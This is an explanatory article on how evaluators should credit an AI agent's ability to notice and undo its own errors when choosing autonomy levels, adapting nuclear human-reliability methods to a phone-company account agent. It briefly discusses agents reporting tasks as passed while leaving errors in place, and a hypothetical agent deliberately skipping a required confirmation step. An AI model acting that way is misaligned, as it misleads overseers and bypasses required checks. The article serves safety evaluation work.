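# Crediting error recovery when judging whether an AI agent is safe to deploy

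## Errors, recovery and the deployment decision

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and software tools to act. It looks up records, changes them, reads the result and decides what to do next. Before an organisation lets an agent act on real accounts or machines, an evaluator has to estimate how often it will do harm and how closely people need to supervise it. The evaluator can start with error rates, but agents sometimes notice and undo their own errors, so the evaluator also has to decide how much that ability should lower the estimate. Recovery credit is the reduction in an estimated failure probability that an analyst allows because errors may be undone in time. Safety engineers in the nuclear industry have given human operators recovery credit since the 1980s, and most of the rules for doing it carefully come from them.

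Suppose a phone company runs an agent that makes 10,000 changes to customer accounts a month, such as switching plans, adding data and turning roaming on or off. It gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 100 errors a month. If the agent catches and reverses 95 of those errors within a minute, few customers will notice. If it catches none, a hundred customers a month will get a wrong bill or have no service abroad. The agent needs far more supervision in the second case, even though its error rate is the same.

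In one of the hundred cases, a customer with two lines asks for roaming on the first, and the agent enables it on the second. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of what agents do after an error, gives roaming on the wrong line as an example of a silent error, because the phone system returns a success message. Anything that alerts the agent to the error has to come from another source.

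### What counts as recovery

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents recover from their own errors, defines an error as an incorrect system state that may lead to failure. Here the word also covers the wrong action that produced the state. A failure is an error whose effect nobody corrected in time to prevent harm to the task or the system. For example, enabling roaming on the wrong phone line is an error. It can still be corrected until the customer lands without service or the other line starts to run up charges, at which point it becomes a failure.

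Detection means noticing the error, and correction means removing its effect. Recovery requires both before the error turns into a failure, and the correction must be complete. Dokme and colleagues count a repair only if, when the run ends, the wrong effect is gone and everything that should have stayed untouched is intact. In one part of their benchmark, where agents received repair guidance, four of the 25 runs that corrected the error had damaged other protected data. When a customer is in the conversation, Dokme and colleagues give their top grade only if the agent also tells the customer about the error and finishes the job, which goes beyond recovery as defined here.

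Retrying a failed call is a different matter. When a request to the billing system times out and the agent sends it again, no account was wrong at any point. Duan and colleagues do count an agent's built-in retries as self-recovery. That suits their question, which is when a person should step in, but it means their recovery figures cannot go straight into an estimate about wrong account changes. A time-out produces an error message, and roaming on the wrong line does not. (Retrying can even create an error, if the first request had gone through after all and the customer now pays twice.)

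An agent can also finish the task without recovering from its error. It might see that the first line still has no roaming, enable it there and close the request, leaving roaming on for the second line. This happens often enough to make task success an unreliable measure of recovery. In the part of the benchmark that simulates personal apps, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test had left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Agents that recover may still not finish the task. Duan and colleagues report that agents completed only 60% of the tasks in runs where they recovered from every recorded error.

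Prevention stops an error before it takes effect. Suppose the agent reads the line number back before it changes anything, and the customer notices that it is wrong. The agent has made no wrong change, so there is nothing to recover from, and the check has lowered the error rate. An evaluator who measures the 1% error rate with this check on, and then also counts the check as a chance to notice errors, has credited one safeguard twice.

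### The residual error rate

Let p be the raw error rate, meaning how often errors occur before any recovery counts. Let d be the chance that the agent notices an error in time, and c the chance that it fully corrects an error once it has noticed. The agent then recovers from a share dc of its errors, and the others remain:

residual error rate = p(1 − dc)

As an illustration, if p = 0.01, d = 0.6 and c = 0.8, then dc = 0.48 and the residual error rate is 0.01 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.0052. Over a month at the phone company, the agent makes 100 errors, notices 60 in time and corrects 48. Of the 52 that remain, 40 were not noticed in time and 12 were noticed but not corrected. The recovery credit is the drop from 0.01 to 0.0052, a 48% reduction.

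Most of the errors that remain here are ones the agent fails to detect. Perfect correction (c = 1) would still leave 40 errors a month, because the agent cannot set out to fix what it has not noticed. Perfect detection with c still at 0.8 would leave 20. So a developer who wants this agent to do less damage should probably improve detection first, even though skill at repair is easier to demonstrate.

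Testers can also easily measure the wrong thing. The value of c applies to errors that the agent noticed by itself. If a tester points out an error and the agent then fixes it, the test gives some evidence about c but none about d. Dokme and colleagues separate the two by running each agent from the same error several times, once with no help and then with increasing amounts, starting with only a notice that some earlier action was a mistake.

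Evaluators cannot always measure d and c separately. Of the 725 recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded, 172 had no identifiable moment at which the agent recognised the error. They describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then picks the right product and moves on without giving any sign that it had diagnosed the problem. In such cases an evaluator can measure only the overall share of errors recovered. The formula requires only that share, but the evaluator can't tell from it which half of the process is weak.

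Using one pair of values for d and c also averages over very different errors. The agent might reverse nearly every wrong roaming change but be unable to retrieve a phone number it released to somebody else. For the released number, c is zero, so the residual error rate equals the raw error rate however quickly the agent notices. An evaluator who knows of such differences should calculate the residual error rate separately for each kind of error and add the results.

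### Where the method comes from

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how often people fail at tasks in hazardous systems. Its estimates usually go into a larger calculation called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which covers what can go wrong in a plant, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use PRA when they review plant owners' requests to amend their licences, and *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes an HRA method that the NRC developed for such work. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the NRC, traces the field to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. The basic quantity in HRA is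 the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task, either by leaving out a required action or by taking a wrong one. Kelly and Boring put the HEP between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for average performance, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for exceptionally good performance. The phone company's agent, at 1 in 100, would be at the weak end of average, though the tasks are so different that the comparison may not mean much.

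Analysts had to model recovery because a bare error rate overstates how often a plant comes to harm. People make errors constantly, but most do no harm because people check their own work, and a second checker, an alarm or an automatic safety system catches many of the errors they miss. Under the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), a human error enters the risk model only if it goes unrecovered and leads to the loss of a component, system or function. HRA analysts therefore start from a base error rate and adjust it for recovery, among other things. The NRC also excludes malevolent behaviour from its definition of human error. The same limit should hold for agents, because the values of d and c describe mistakes, and an agent that intended harm would have no reason to undo it.

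(The vocabulary can trip up a reader who goes to the nuclear literature. In a PRA, "recovery" usually means restoring a function that has already failed, by some route other than repairing the broken part. Kelly and Boring distinguish this from the HRA sense, an action that corrects the failure of another action. The HRA sense is the one that carries over to agents.)

A small example from Kelly and Boring's course has the same form as the formula. To isolate a reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat, operators must restore signal power, restore control power and close a valve. Each step has an HEP of 0.01. If they fail to close the valve, they can close a second one, but they fail at that half the time. The chance that both valves stay open is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Adding the probabilities of the three ways to fail gives 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.025 for the whole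 task, compared with 0.03 without the second valve.

So recovery halves one of the errors but cuts the total by only a sixth, because the model includes no recovery from the two power errors. Similarly, if the phone company's agent recovers from half of its wrong roaming changes, that does not justify halving the error rate across all 10,000 changes. An analyst also may not simply choose a figure like the 0.5 above, because HRA has rules for when to credit a chance to recover and how much credit to give.

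### Autonomy levels and two opposite mistakes

An autonomy level is a defined degree of freedom to act without a person's approval or supervision. At a low level, the phone company's agent might draft each change and wait for a clerk to approve it. At a higher level, the agent makes the changes itself and a clerk reviews them at the end of the day. At a still higher level, nobody checks the changes unless a customer complains. The level can vary with the action, so that the agent can switch roaming on or off without approval but needs approval to cancel a number. A deployment decision is largely a choice among these levels. The residual error rate matters to that choice because each higher level removes some of the human checking that might have caught the 52 errors the agent left behind.

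Giving no credit for recovery seems cautious, and it is sometimes enough to make that choice. If the company can tolerate 100 wrong changes a month, the agent passes and nobody needs to estimate d or c. In its 2005 guide to good practice in HRA, the NRC accepts such pessimistic shortcuts where they are enough to settle the question. It also warns that using pessimism to justify skipping the analysis can hide weaknesses in how a plant operates.

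Giving agents no credit for recovery also makes a self-correcting agent look worse than it is, and can lead the company to buy a more harmful one. A rival agent might get only 0.7% of changes wrong, or 70 a month. If it notices a fifth of its errors and corrects half of those, it fixes 7 and leaves 63. The first agent makes 100 errors but leaves 52. On raw error rates the company would choose the rival, and more of its customers would end up with wrong accounts.

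Loose credit has the opposite effect and makes an unsafe agent look acceptable. Suppose the evaluator tests the first agent on failed calls and missing acknowledgements. The agent notices 90% of these errors and fixes 95% of the ones it notices, and the evaluator applies both figures to account changes. The estimate is 0.01 × (1 − 0.855), or about 15 uncorrected errors a month. If the company's limit is 20, it lets the agent work without review, and the agent actually leaves 52. The estimate is too low because the test used errors that are far easier to notice than roaming on the wrong line. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, since the formula is right and the inputs came from a real test. Dokme and colleagues point out that most existing recovery benchmarks insert conspicuous errors like these, so the easiest published figures to find are also likely to overstate d.

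## How human reliability analysis gives credit for recovery

To credit recovery, an analyst has to ask whether anyone could realistically have caught the error, and then how often they would have done so. The oldest HRA method described here gives analysts probabilities to look up, and a later one lists which checks may be credited for which errors. The NRC's 2022 method gives no numbers for recovery, only conditions that a chance to recover has to meet. The developers of these methods had nuclear plants in mind, but an evaluator can turn nearly every rule into a question about an agent.

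### Recovery branches in THERP

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, interim draft 1980, final edition 1983) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst using THERP splits a job into steps and draws an event tree that forks at each step, with one branch for doing the step correctly and one for getting it wrong. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events. If nobody can recover an error, its branch leads straight to failure. To credit recovery, the analyst adds another fork to the error branch, where the path rejoins the successful one if somebody notices and corrects the error, and otherwise continues to failure.

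One of the handbook's cases can be drawn as a small tree. A maintainer finishes work on a system and should return a valve to its normal position. Swain and Guttmann estimate a 0.05 chance that the maintainer fails to do so, even with a written checklist, because maintainers see their job as fixing things and not as restoring valves. The supervisor could catch the omission, so the error branch splits again. But Swain and Guttmann estimate a 0.9 chance (range 0.8 to 0.99) that the supervisor wrongly believes the valve is back in position. The chance that the valve stays in the wrong position is therefore 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

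Swain and Guttmann then drop the credit. It lowers their estimate from 0.05 to 0.045, which means very little when the estimate has a range of 0.01 to 0.1, so they round it back up to 0.05. They do the same for an operator who receives a single spoken instruction. The operator fails to carry it out once in 1,000 times and the supervisor misses the failure nine times in ten, which gives 0.0009, and they round this to 0.001. They warn that a less conservative approach could lead an analyst to conclude, far too optimistically, that supervisors catch most of their crews' critical errors.

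The supervisor's figure is so high because staff carry out single spoken instructions dependably enough that supervisors seldom check. Swain and Guttmann give no credit for checking, and the remaining 0.1 is the chance that some secondary effect alerts the supervisor. An agent that gets 99% of its changes right could easily lead the clerk who oversees it to check just as seldom. So an evaluator should ask how often the clerk opens the account rather than assuming that the agent did what it was told.

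People catch many more errors when checking is their assigned task. According to the handbook, a person on an inspection round who ticks off each item while looking at it fails to recognise a wrong status 1% of the time. This rises to 10% if the person looks at several items and then ticks them all. Swain and Guttmann expect inspectors to misuse a checklist this way half the time, and some of the handbook's reviewers thought even that was too optimistic. An even mix of the two habits gives a miss rate of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.055, more than five times the rate for careful inspection.

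If these figures carried over to the phone company, 1 of the agent's 100 wrong changes a month would remain after careful item-by-item review, 10 after batch review, and 90 under a supervisor who trusts the agent. There is no good reason to think the figures carry over exactly, but the wide spread suggests that "a human reviews the changes" is too vague to earn credit. The evaluator needs to know whether the reviewer opens each account before approving the change or approves a screenful of changes at a time.

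The handbook also has a checklist for judging written procedures, which is relevant to agents that check their own work. It treats ticking or initialling one's own steps as a useful reminder, but one too open to abuse to serve as a control. If an error would otherwise go undetected, somebody else has to verify the step. Someone verifying a valve should look at its position, not just at log entries and tags. For the phone company, the equivalent is querying the account instead of just reading the agent's log. If the agent enables roaming on the wrong line, the log will still contain a success message, so a checker who reads only the log will probably approve the change.

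Some errors are easy for the person who made them to notice. Swain and Guttmann describe an operator who has to restore three valves from memory. If the operator misremembers one valve's number, the valve with that number will probably be an obviously wrong choice, and an experienced operator will generally recover completely. If the operator forgets a valve altogether, nothing prompts a correction unless the control room has a position display that somebody reads, or the omission affects other plant functions. Swain and Guttmann consider recovery from errors in spoken instructions too dependent on the situation for any general estimate. An evaluator can likewise ask whether each kind of agent error produces an obvious mismatch. Entering a wrong phone number produces one if the number belongs to no account, but not if it belongs to the customer's other line.

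Analysts also need to add recovery at the right point in the calculation. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, make it the tenth of twelve steps, after the analyst has estimated the basic error probabilities, adjusted them for working conditions and allowed for dependence between tasks. This order leaves a record of the error probabilities before recovery, and an evaluator of agents should be able to produce the equivalent error rate. If a developer can supply only an error rate that already includes recovery, nobody can tell how much the agent's safety depends on its ability to correct its own errors.

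A human reliability analysis may give no credit for a recovery even when it is feasible. In a THERP exercise on a coolant leak, Kelly and Boring ask trainees to name a feasible recovery for one of the operators' steps and then explain why the analysis might not have credited it.

### Which checks count against which errors

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published the cause-based decision tree method in 1992. It covers mistakes a crew makes in working out what to do, and divides them into eight failure mechanisms. Four concern the information that reaches the crew, and four the crew's use of procedures. For each mechanism, the analyst answers questions along a decision tree to get a probability, and may then multiply it by a recovery factor if somebody could catch the mistake.

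*Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis* (Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter, 2016) lists the five sources of recovery that the method recognises. In self-review, the person who made the decision revisits it. Extra crew are staff beyond the minimum that the risk study assumes, sometimes from a neighbouring reactor that shares the control room. The shift technical advisor oversees the crew's response. A shift change brings in new people. An emergency response facility follows events from another location.

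The table shows which sources can receive credit against which mechanisms. A number is a fixed multiplier, so 0.5 halves the probability. "Calculated" means the analyst works out the multiplier from the degree of dependence between the original error and the failure to correct it. "NC" means no credit.

| Failure mechanism | Self-review | Extra crew | Technical advisor | Shift change | Emergency facility |
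|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information not available | NC | 0.5 | NC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure of attention | Calculated | NC | Calculated | Calculated | Calculated |
| Data misread or miscommunicated | NC | NC | Calculated | Calculated | Calculated |
| Information misleading | NC | 0.5 | Calculated | Calculated | 0.1 |
| Procedure step skipped (tree branches a to h) | Calculated | 0.5 | NC | Calculated | Calculated |
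| Procedure step skipped (tree branch i) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Calculated | Calculated | Calculated |
| Instruction misinterpreted | NC | 0.5 | Calculated | Calculated | Calculated |
| Decision logic misinterpreted | NC | 0.5 | Calculated | Calculated | Calculated |
| Deliberate violation | NC | Calculated | Calculated | NC | NC |

Self-review gets credit for only two of the eight mechanisms, failures of attention and skipped steps. In these lapses, the person knew what to do and would probably notice the mistake on a second look. Someone who has misunderstood an instruction is likely to misunderstand it again, which is presumably why self-review gets no credit there. An evaluator should therefore ask why the agent enabled roaming on the wrong line. If it identified the right line but passed the wrong number to the phone system, a second look might help. If it misread which line the customer meant,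 its own review would get no credit under the EPRI table, and any credit would have to come from a check by someone else.

The row for deliberate violations covers staff who knowingly depart from a procedure, but not sabotage. Bell and Swain assume that these staff believe their own way is safer, cheaper or more efficient, or that the procedure is unnecessary. Only extra crew and the technical advisor can earn credit for recovery. Self-review gets none because a person who broke the rule on purpose has no mistake to discover. Shift changes and the emergency facility also get none, perhaps because people who arrive later or watch from elsewhere depend on what the crew tells them.

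Suppose the phone company's agent has to ask the customer to confirm each change, but it skips this step because it considers the request clear enough. The evaluator should ask whether the agent knew it was breaking the rule. If it did, the evaluator should give its self-review no credit and look for a person or a separate monitor watching while the agent acts.

Even where the table allows credit, the source has to be present and able to see the problem. The original guidance told analysts to credit only factors that were certain to operate but did not identify them, which left room for analysts to disagree. In 2014 EPRI drew up preliminary guidance with a further decision tree for each source, and Presley and colleagues describe the conditions:

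- A shift change counts only if the time window is longer than a shift. The handover must come after the cue and must reveal the error, with enough time left to act before the reactor core is damaged. Very few operator actions in a study of a plant at full power qualify.
- The emergency facility counts only if the plant's emergency plan requires staff to activate it, which generally takes 60 minutes. Its staff won't know that the control room skipped a step, but they will notice the water level falling in a steam generator as a result.
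- The technical advisor, who need not be in the control room at all times, counts only when present, and only if the error affects something the advisor is expected to monitor.

The phone company can apply the same tests to its own checks. An end-of-day review is a kind of shift change, and it gets no credit for catching a roaming error that will strand a customer in an hour. A fraud team that watches for unusual charges is more like the emergency facility. It can't see that the agent chose the wrong line, but it might notice a large bill on the other line. For each check, the evaluator should ask whether it is running when the error happens and whether the error will show up in the data it monitors.

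### Why self-review needs a second cue

Presley and colleagues allow credit for self-review only if a second cue would prompt the person reading the procedure to revisit the earlier decision. A crew that has missed the first cue or responded wrongly to it has no particular reason to reconsider without a new alarm or a procedure step that returns to the same decision. Many emergency procedures are designed to provide this second cue by looping a crew that has missed a key step back to that step.

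The second cue also has to come early enough. The time available for recovery is

T_rec = T_sw − T_d2 − T_cog − T_exe

where T_sw is the time window, T_d2 is the time at which the second cue arrives, T_cog is the time needed to work out what to do and T_exe is the time needed to do it. Suppose that corrective action stops helping 60 minutes after the event begins. The second cue arrives at 20 minutes, the crew needs 5 minutes to think and 10 to act:

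T_rec = 60 − 20 − 5 − 10 = 25 minutes

The crew earns credit only if T_rec is greater than zero. If the second cue arrived at 45 minutes, T_rec would be 60 − 45 − 5 − 10 = 0, and the analyst would have to treat the error as unrecoverable by self-review. A longer T_rec earns more credit. A T_rec of 25 minutes falls in the 15-to-30-minute band, to which EPRI's software assigns moderate dependence between the error and the failure to correct it.

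The formula also guards against counting recovery time from the wrong cue. Suppose the first cue came at 5 minutes. Recovery time shouldn't be counted from that cue, because the crew had already failed to respond to it correctly. An analyst who used it by mistake would get 60 − 5 − 5 − 10 = 40 minutes, which falls in the low-dependence band and earns more credit.

Suppose the agent enables roaming on the wrong line 60 minutes before a customer lands abroad. Twenty minutes later, a routine text message goes to that line, and the customer's partner replies that nobody on it is travelling, which is the second cue. The agent might work out what happened in a few seconds, while a crew would need 5 minutes, but this raises T_rec only from 25 minutes to about 30. If the company sends no such message, the agent's speed doesn't matter, because it has no second cue to respond to. The evaluator should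 therefore ask what new information will reach the agent after the error, and when. There may well be none if the agent's session ends as soon as it reports success.

### A recovery factor without reference values

IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC method that Xing and colleagues describe, splits a human action into critical tasks, the steps that people have to get right for the action to succeed. Each critical task can fail in up to five ways: people fail to detect something, to understand it, to decide correctly, to carry out the action or to coordinate between teams. For each of these failure modes that applies, the analyst calculates

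error probability = base probability × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

The weights w represent conditions that make errors more likely, such as poor training or badly designed displays, and R is the recovery factor. If the base probability is 0.001 and two conditions have weights of 3 and 2, the bracket comes to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which raises the error probability to 0.004. A recovery factor of 2 then halves this to 0.002.

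The default value of R is 1, which gives no credit for recovery. An analyst who wants a larger value has to justify it. Xing and colleagues give no reference values because they say the potential for recovery depends too much on the situation. For example, a crew performing a well-practised procedure in the control room may have a much better chance of recovering than someone doing a rare task elsewhere in the plant. Xing and colleagues insist that R come from a systematic assessment of the particular scenario and never be a generic discount. An evaluator of an AI agent can also start at 1 and raise R only if evidence from that agent doing that job justifies it.

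The recovery factor is easy to relate to the earlier formula for the residual error rate, p(1 − dc). Dividing by R has the same effect as multiplying by (1 − dc), so

R = 1 / (1 − dc)

For the phone company's agent, with dc = 0.48, R is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. The same conversion puts the older methods on one scale. THERP's trusting supervisor, who misses nine errors in ten, would have an R of about 1.1. An EPRI multiplier of 0.5 corresponds to an R of 2, and the multiplier of 0.1 for an emergency facility faced with misleading information corresponds to an R of 10. A developer who proposes an R of 10 for an agent is claiming that it fully recovers from nine errors in ten, and the claim is easier to test in that form.

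Before choosing a value, the analyst has to show that recovery is feasible. An opportunity to recover has to meet all four criteria set by Xing and colleagues.

First, the crew must have a recovery path, meaning they can go back to the point of failure and perform the task correctly, which rules out irreversible tasks. For an agent, the evaluator should ask whether its tools let it undo the particular change it got wrong and make the right one.

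People must also have cues that let them recognise the failure, such as a later procedure step that verifies an earlier one, an unexpected instrument response or a new alarm. Likewise, the agent must see something that would look different if it had chosen the correct line.

The third criterion is that at least one crew member is responsible for monitoring the plant and detecting those cues. This is easy to overlook with software. The phone system may record that roaming is active on a line whose owner hasn't travelled, but that record helps only if a person or program still has the job of checking it after the agent has closed the request.

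Finally, the cue has to come early enough to leave time for recovery. The evaluator can check this with the T_rec formula, using times measured on the company's own systems.

Xing and colleagues assume that a crew that fails at one task carries on with the others and so has opportunities to notice what went wrong. An agent that makes a wrong change halfway through a long request may have similar opportunities. If the wrong change is the last step, the agent has none unless somebody adds a verification step. Evaluators should therefore ask what work the agent has left after each point where an error can occur.

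The value of R can also differ between failure modes of the same task. When operators carry out an action wrongly, their best chance of recovery usually comes from noticing that the plant isn't responding as it should. That feedback may be less useful if they misunderstood the situation to begin with, because the plant may be doing exactly what they expected. For an agent, the evaluator should ask for separate recovery figures for misunderstood requests and for badly executed ones. (Xing and colleagues also caution that their base probabilities already reflect some self-checking and peer checking, so adding a recovery factor can count the same safeguard twice.)

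A recovery factor can't fix a shortage of time. IDHEAS-ECA calculates the chance of running out of time separately, as P_t, and combines it with P_c, the chance of failing through the errors described above:

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Suppose P_c is 0.004 before recovery and P_t is 0.01, for a total of about 0.014. An R of 10 cuts P_c to 0.0004, but the total falls only to about 0.0104 because R does not affect P_t.

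Xing and colleagues also treat the times as distributions, whereas the T_rec example used single values. Most crews finish an action in around the median time, but a few take much longer and may miss the window. They warn that using a single value for the time available underestimates P_t. An agent's median repair time of 30 seconds could be misleading in the same way if some repairs wait an hour for a clerk's approval. The evaluator should therefore ask for the slowest repair times as well as the typical one.

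### Recovering an error, recovery actions and repair

In PRA, a recovery action restores a lost function by getting around a failed part. It enters the plant model as a new event with its own probability, whereas Xing and colleagues credit the recovery of an error inside the error probability, through R. Repair, which fixes the failed part itself, is distinct from both.

A case in Whitehead (1987), *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, shows the difference between a recovery action and a repair. It starts with a cut set, a combination of events that leads to a bad outcome, in this case possible damage to the reactor core. An emergency power supply fails, a breaker and a pump fail in two cooling systems, and the control circuit that should open a valve also fails, which removes the last means of getting water into the reactor. The cut set has a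 probability of 1.65 in a million. The analyst decides that only the valve failure is recoverable, because the valve has a hand crank and somebody can reach it. Cranking the valve open is a recovery action because it gets the water flowing without fixing the control circuit, which would be a repair.

Whitehead divides the recovery action into diagnosis and action. The time left for diagnosis is the total time available minus the time needed to reach the valve and open it. In this case the operators have 80 minutes. If, as an illustration, reaching and opening the valve takes 20, they have 60 minutes to realise what they need to do. Whitehead takes the chance that they fail to diagnose the problem in that time from drills in a control-room simulator, and the chance that they fail to carry out the action from THERP. The chance that recovery fails is

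P(no recovery) = P(no diagnosis) + P(no action) − P(no diagnosis) × P(no action)

With illustrative values of 0.05 for diagnosis and 0.1 for action, this gives 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.145. Multiplying the cut set's probability by 0.145 lowers it from 1.65 in a million to about 0.24 in a million.

NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* explains that HRA techniques can't cover repair, because nobody can know how people would repair a component without knowing exactly why it failed. If analysts credit repair at all, they typically use records of how long real repairs have taken.

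All three can occur at the phone company. If the agent enables roaming on the wrong line and then corrects it, it has recovered its error, and the residual error rate should account for the correction. If the roaming system goes down and the agent gets the customer connected by issuing a temporary SIM from a partner network, that is a recovery action. It lowers the risk from outages but doesn't show how well the agent handles its own errors. If engineers restore the roaming system, that is a repair. When a developer reports that an agent "recovers" from 90% of problems, the evaluator should ask which of these the figure includes.

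### Conditions for crediting a recovery action

The NRC's 2005 guide lists ten considerations for analysts who want to add a recovery action to a plant model. These considerations concern recovery actions rather than corrected errors, but they overlap heavily with the four criteria in IDHEAS-ECA and more fully cover practical matters such as staffing, training and equipment. The table pairs each consideration with a question about the phone company's agent.

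| Consideration for a recovery action | Question about the agent |
|---|---|
| What failure does the action recover? | Which wrong change is the agent supposed to put right? |
| Are the cues clear, and do they come in time? | What will tell the agent that something is wrong, and when? |
| Is this the most logical action, given the cues? | Would those signals lead the agent to this fix or to a different one? |
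| Is the action something other than a repair? | Does the fix depend on engineers mending a broken system? |
| Is there time to diagnose the problem and act? | Can the agent finish before the customer lands? |
| Are there enough people? | If the fix requires a clerk's approval, is a clerk on duty? |
| Is there a procedure for it? | Do the agent's instructions cover this situation? |
| Has the crew trained on it, how well and how often? | Has anyone tested this version of the agent on this fix? |
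| Can people reach the equipment safely? | Does the agent have permission to use the tool it needs? |
| Will the equipment work, given everything else that has failed? | Could the fault behind the error also disable that tool? |

In general, an analyst should give no credit for recovery if any of these conditions is unmet. The NRC does not let strength in one condition make up for the absence of another, so the analyst gives no credit for excellent training if no cue will appear. This is stricter than averaging scores across a checklist, and it probably suits AI agents as well. An agent that knows how to repair an account will still leave the error in place if it lacks permission to edit a closed request.

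The NRC does allow exceptions if the analyst documents the reason. A crew may not need a written procedure for an action that is simple, easy to perform and part of any operator's ordinary skill. Similarly, an evaluator might accept that the agent needs no special instructions to turn roaming off, because it does this many times a day. A later reviewer can use the written reason to check whether the exception still holds after the company changes the agent or its tools.

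An analyst who credits several recoveries in the same sequence should give the later ones a higher chance of failure than they would have alone. The NRC points out that a crew may try one recovery, perhaps several times, before turning to another with less time and fewer resources left. Whitehead suggests considering credit for two recoveries when different groups of people attempt them or when the attempts are an hour or two apart. An evaluator who wants to credit both the agent's own correction and a clerk's would need to consider how much time the clerk will have left once the agent has failed, and whether the agent's attempts will have made the account harder to sort out.

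The analyst still has to estimate the probability that recovery fails, using either an HRA method or data on similar recoveries. The NRC warns that the data have to fit the plant, and gives the example of a plant that plans to cool its reactor with its firewater system. Records from other plants may show how often operators fail to connect such a system, but the analyst has to adjust that figure if those operators could do everything from the control room and this plant's operators have to go out and do it by hand. The same problem arises if an AI agent could edit any account directly in a test but has to submit each correction to a queue in service. The evaluator should check whether the agent had the same tools, permissions and delays in the test as it will have in service.

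## Dependence between an error and its correction

The phone company's agent gets 1% of its changes wrong, which comes to 100 errors a month. Suppose the company adds a second program to check each change, and in tests the checker misses 1% of wrong changes. If the agent's errors are no harder to spot than the errors in the tests, only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all changes should be wrong and go uncaught, or one a month. But the agent's errors may well be harder to spot, because whatever misled the agent can mislead the checker too.

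Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 requests are ambiguous, as when a customer with two lines asks for roaming on "my phone". The agent misunderstands half of them and makes 50 more errors among the other 9,900 requests. The checker reads the same requests and also misunderstands half of the ambiguous ones and 50 of the others. A tester who planted errors in randomly chosen requests would find that the checker misses 1% of them. In real use, both programs misunderstand about 25 of the ambiguous requests and hardly any of the rest, so about 25 errors survive instead of the one expected from a 1% miss rate. This happens because both programs have trouble with the same requests, even though neither influences the other.

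HRA analysts call this dependence, the degree to which one failure makes a later failure more likely. The correct calculation is

chance that an error survives = chance of the error × chance of missing it, given that it occurred

which here comes to 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The same goes for the detection rate d in the formula for the residual error rate, p(1 − dc). It has to describe the errors the agent really makes.

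### THERP's five levels

Swain and Guttmann's handbook gives analysts five levels of dependence between two tasks to choose from. Let N be the chance that the second task, considered alone, fails. Each level has an equation that turns N into the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed. The table applies these equations to an initial error probability of 0.01 and a check with N = 0.01.

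| Dependence | Chance of missing the error | With N = 0.01 | Error made and missed | Errors left in 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

If the check is independent, it lowers the error probability from 0.01 to 0.0001. Under high dependence, the same check lowers it only to about 0.005. The recovery factor R therefore drops from 100 to about 2.

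All five equations have the form a + (1 − a)N, where the weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. However good the checker is, the share of errors it misses can't fall below a. Under high dependence, a checker ten times as accurate (N = 0.001) would still leave 50 errors a month. A weaker checker with N = 0.1 but only low dependence would leave about 15. So a company whose checker tends to fail when the agent does should look for a different kind of checker before paying for a more accurate one.

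### Choosing the level

EPRI's software sets the level of dependence from T_rec, the time available for recovery. Presley and colleagues give the bands as complete dependence at zero minutes, high below 15, moderate from 15 to 30, low from 30 to 60, and none beyond an hour. With N = 0.01, increasing the time available from 14 minutes to 16 cuts the chance of missing the error from 0.505 to 0.15, although no crew improves that much with two more minutes. Fixed bands are attractive because they make estimates more consistent. Presley and colleagues report that estimates for similar actions at different plants could differ by orders of magnitude depending on the analyst.

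When people are doing the work, elapsed time is a reasonable proxy for independence between an error and its correction, since an hour brings new readings, fresh colleagues and perhaps a calmer crew. It works much less well for an agent. If an agent rereads the same conversation an hour later, the words that misled it before will probably mislead it again. An evaluator who applied EPRI's time bands to an agent would give it full credit just for waiting.

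*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), the NRC's newer guidance, focuses on how one human failure changes the conditions for a second. The analyst looks for five relationships between the two failures: the same functions or systems, closeness in time, the same people, the same location and the same procedure. Any of these can create dependence in several ways. A crew may carry a mistaken understanding of the plant from one task to the next, the first failure may leave less time for the second task or make it harder, or both tasks may need the same staff or tools. If none of the five relationships exists, the analyst may treat the failures as independent, although HRA practice may still impose a minimum joint probability.

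For a quick estimate, the analyst gives each applicable source of dependence a value P_d and combines these values with P₂, the second action's own failure probability:

dependent probability = 1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − P_d1)(1 − P_d2)…

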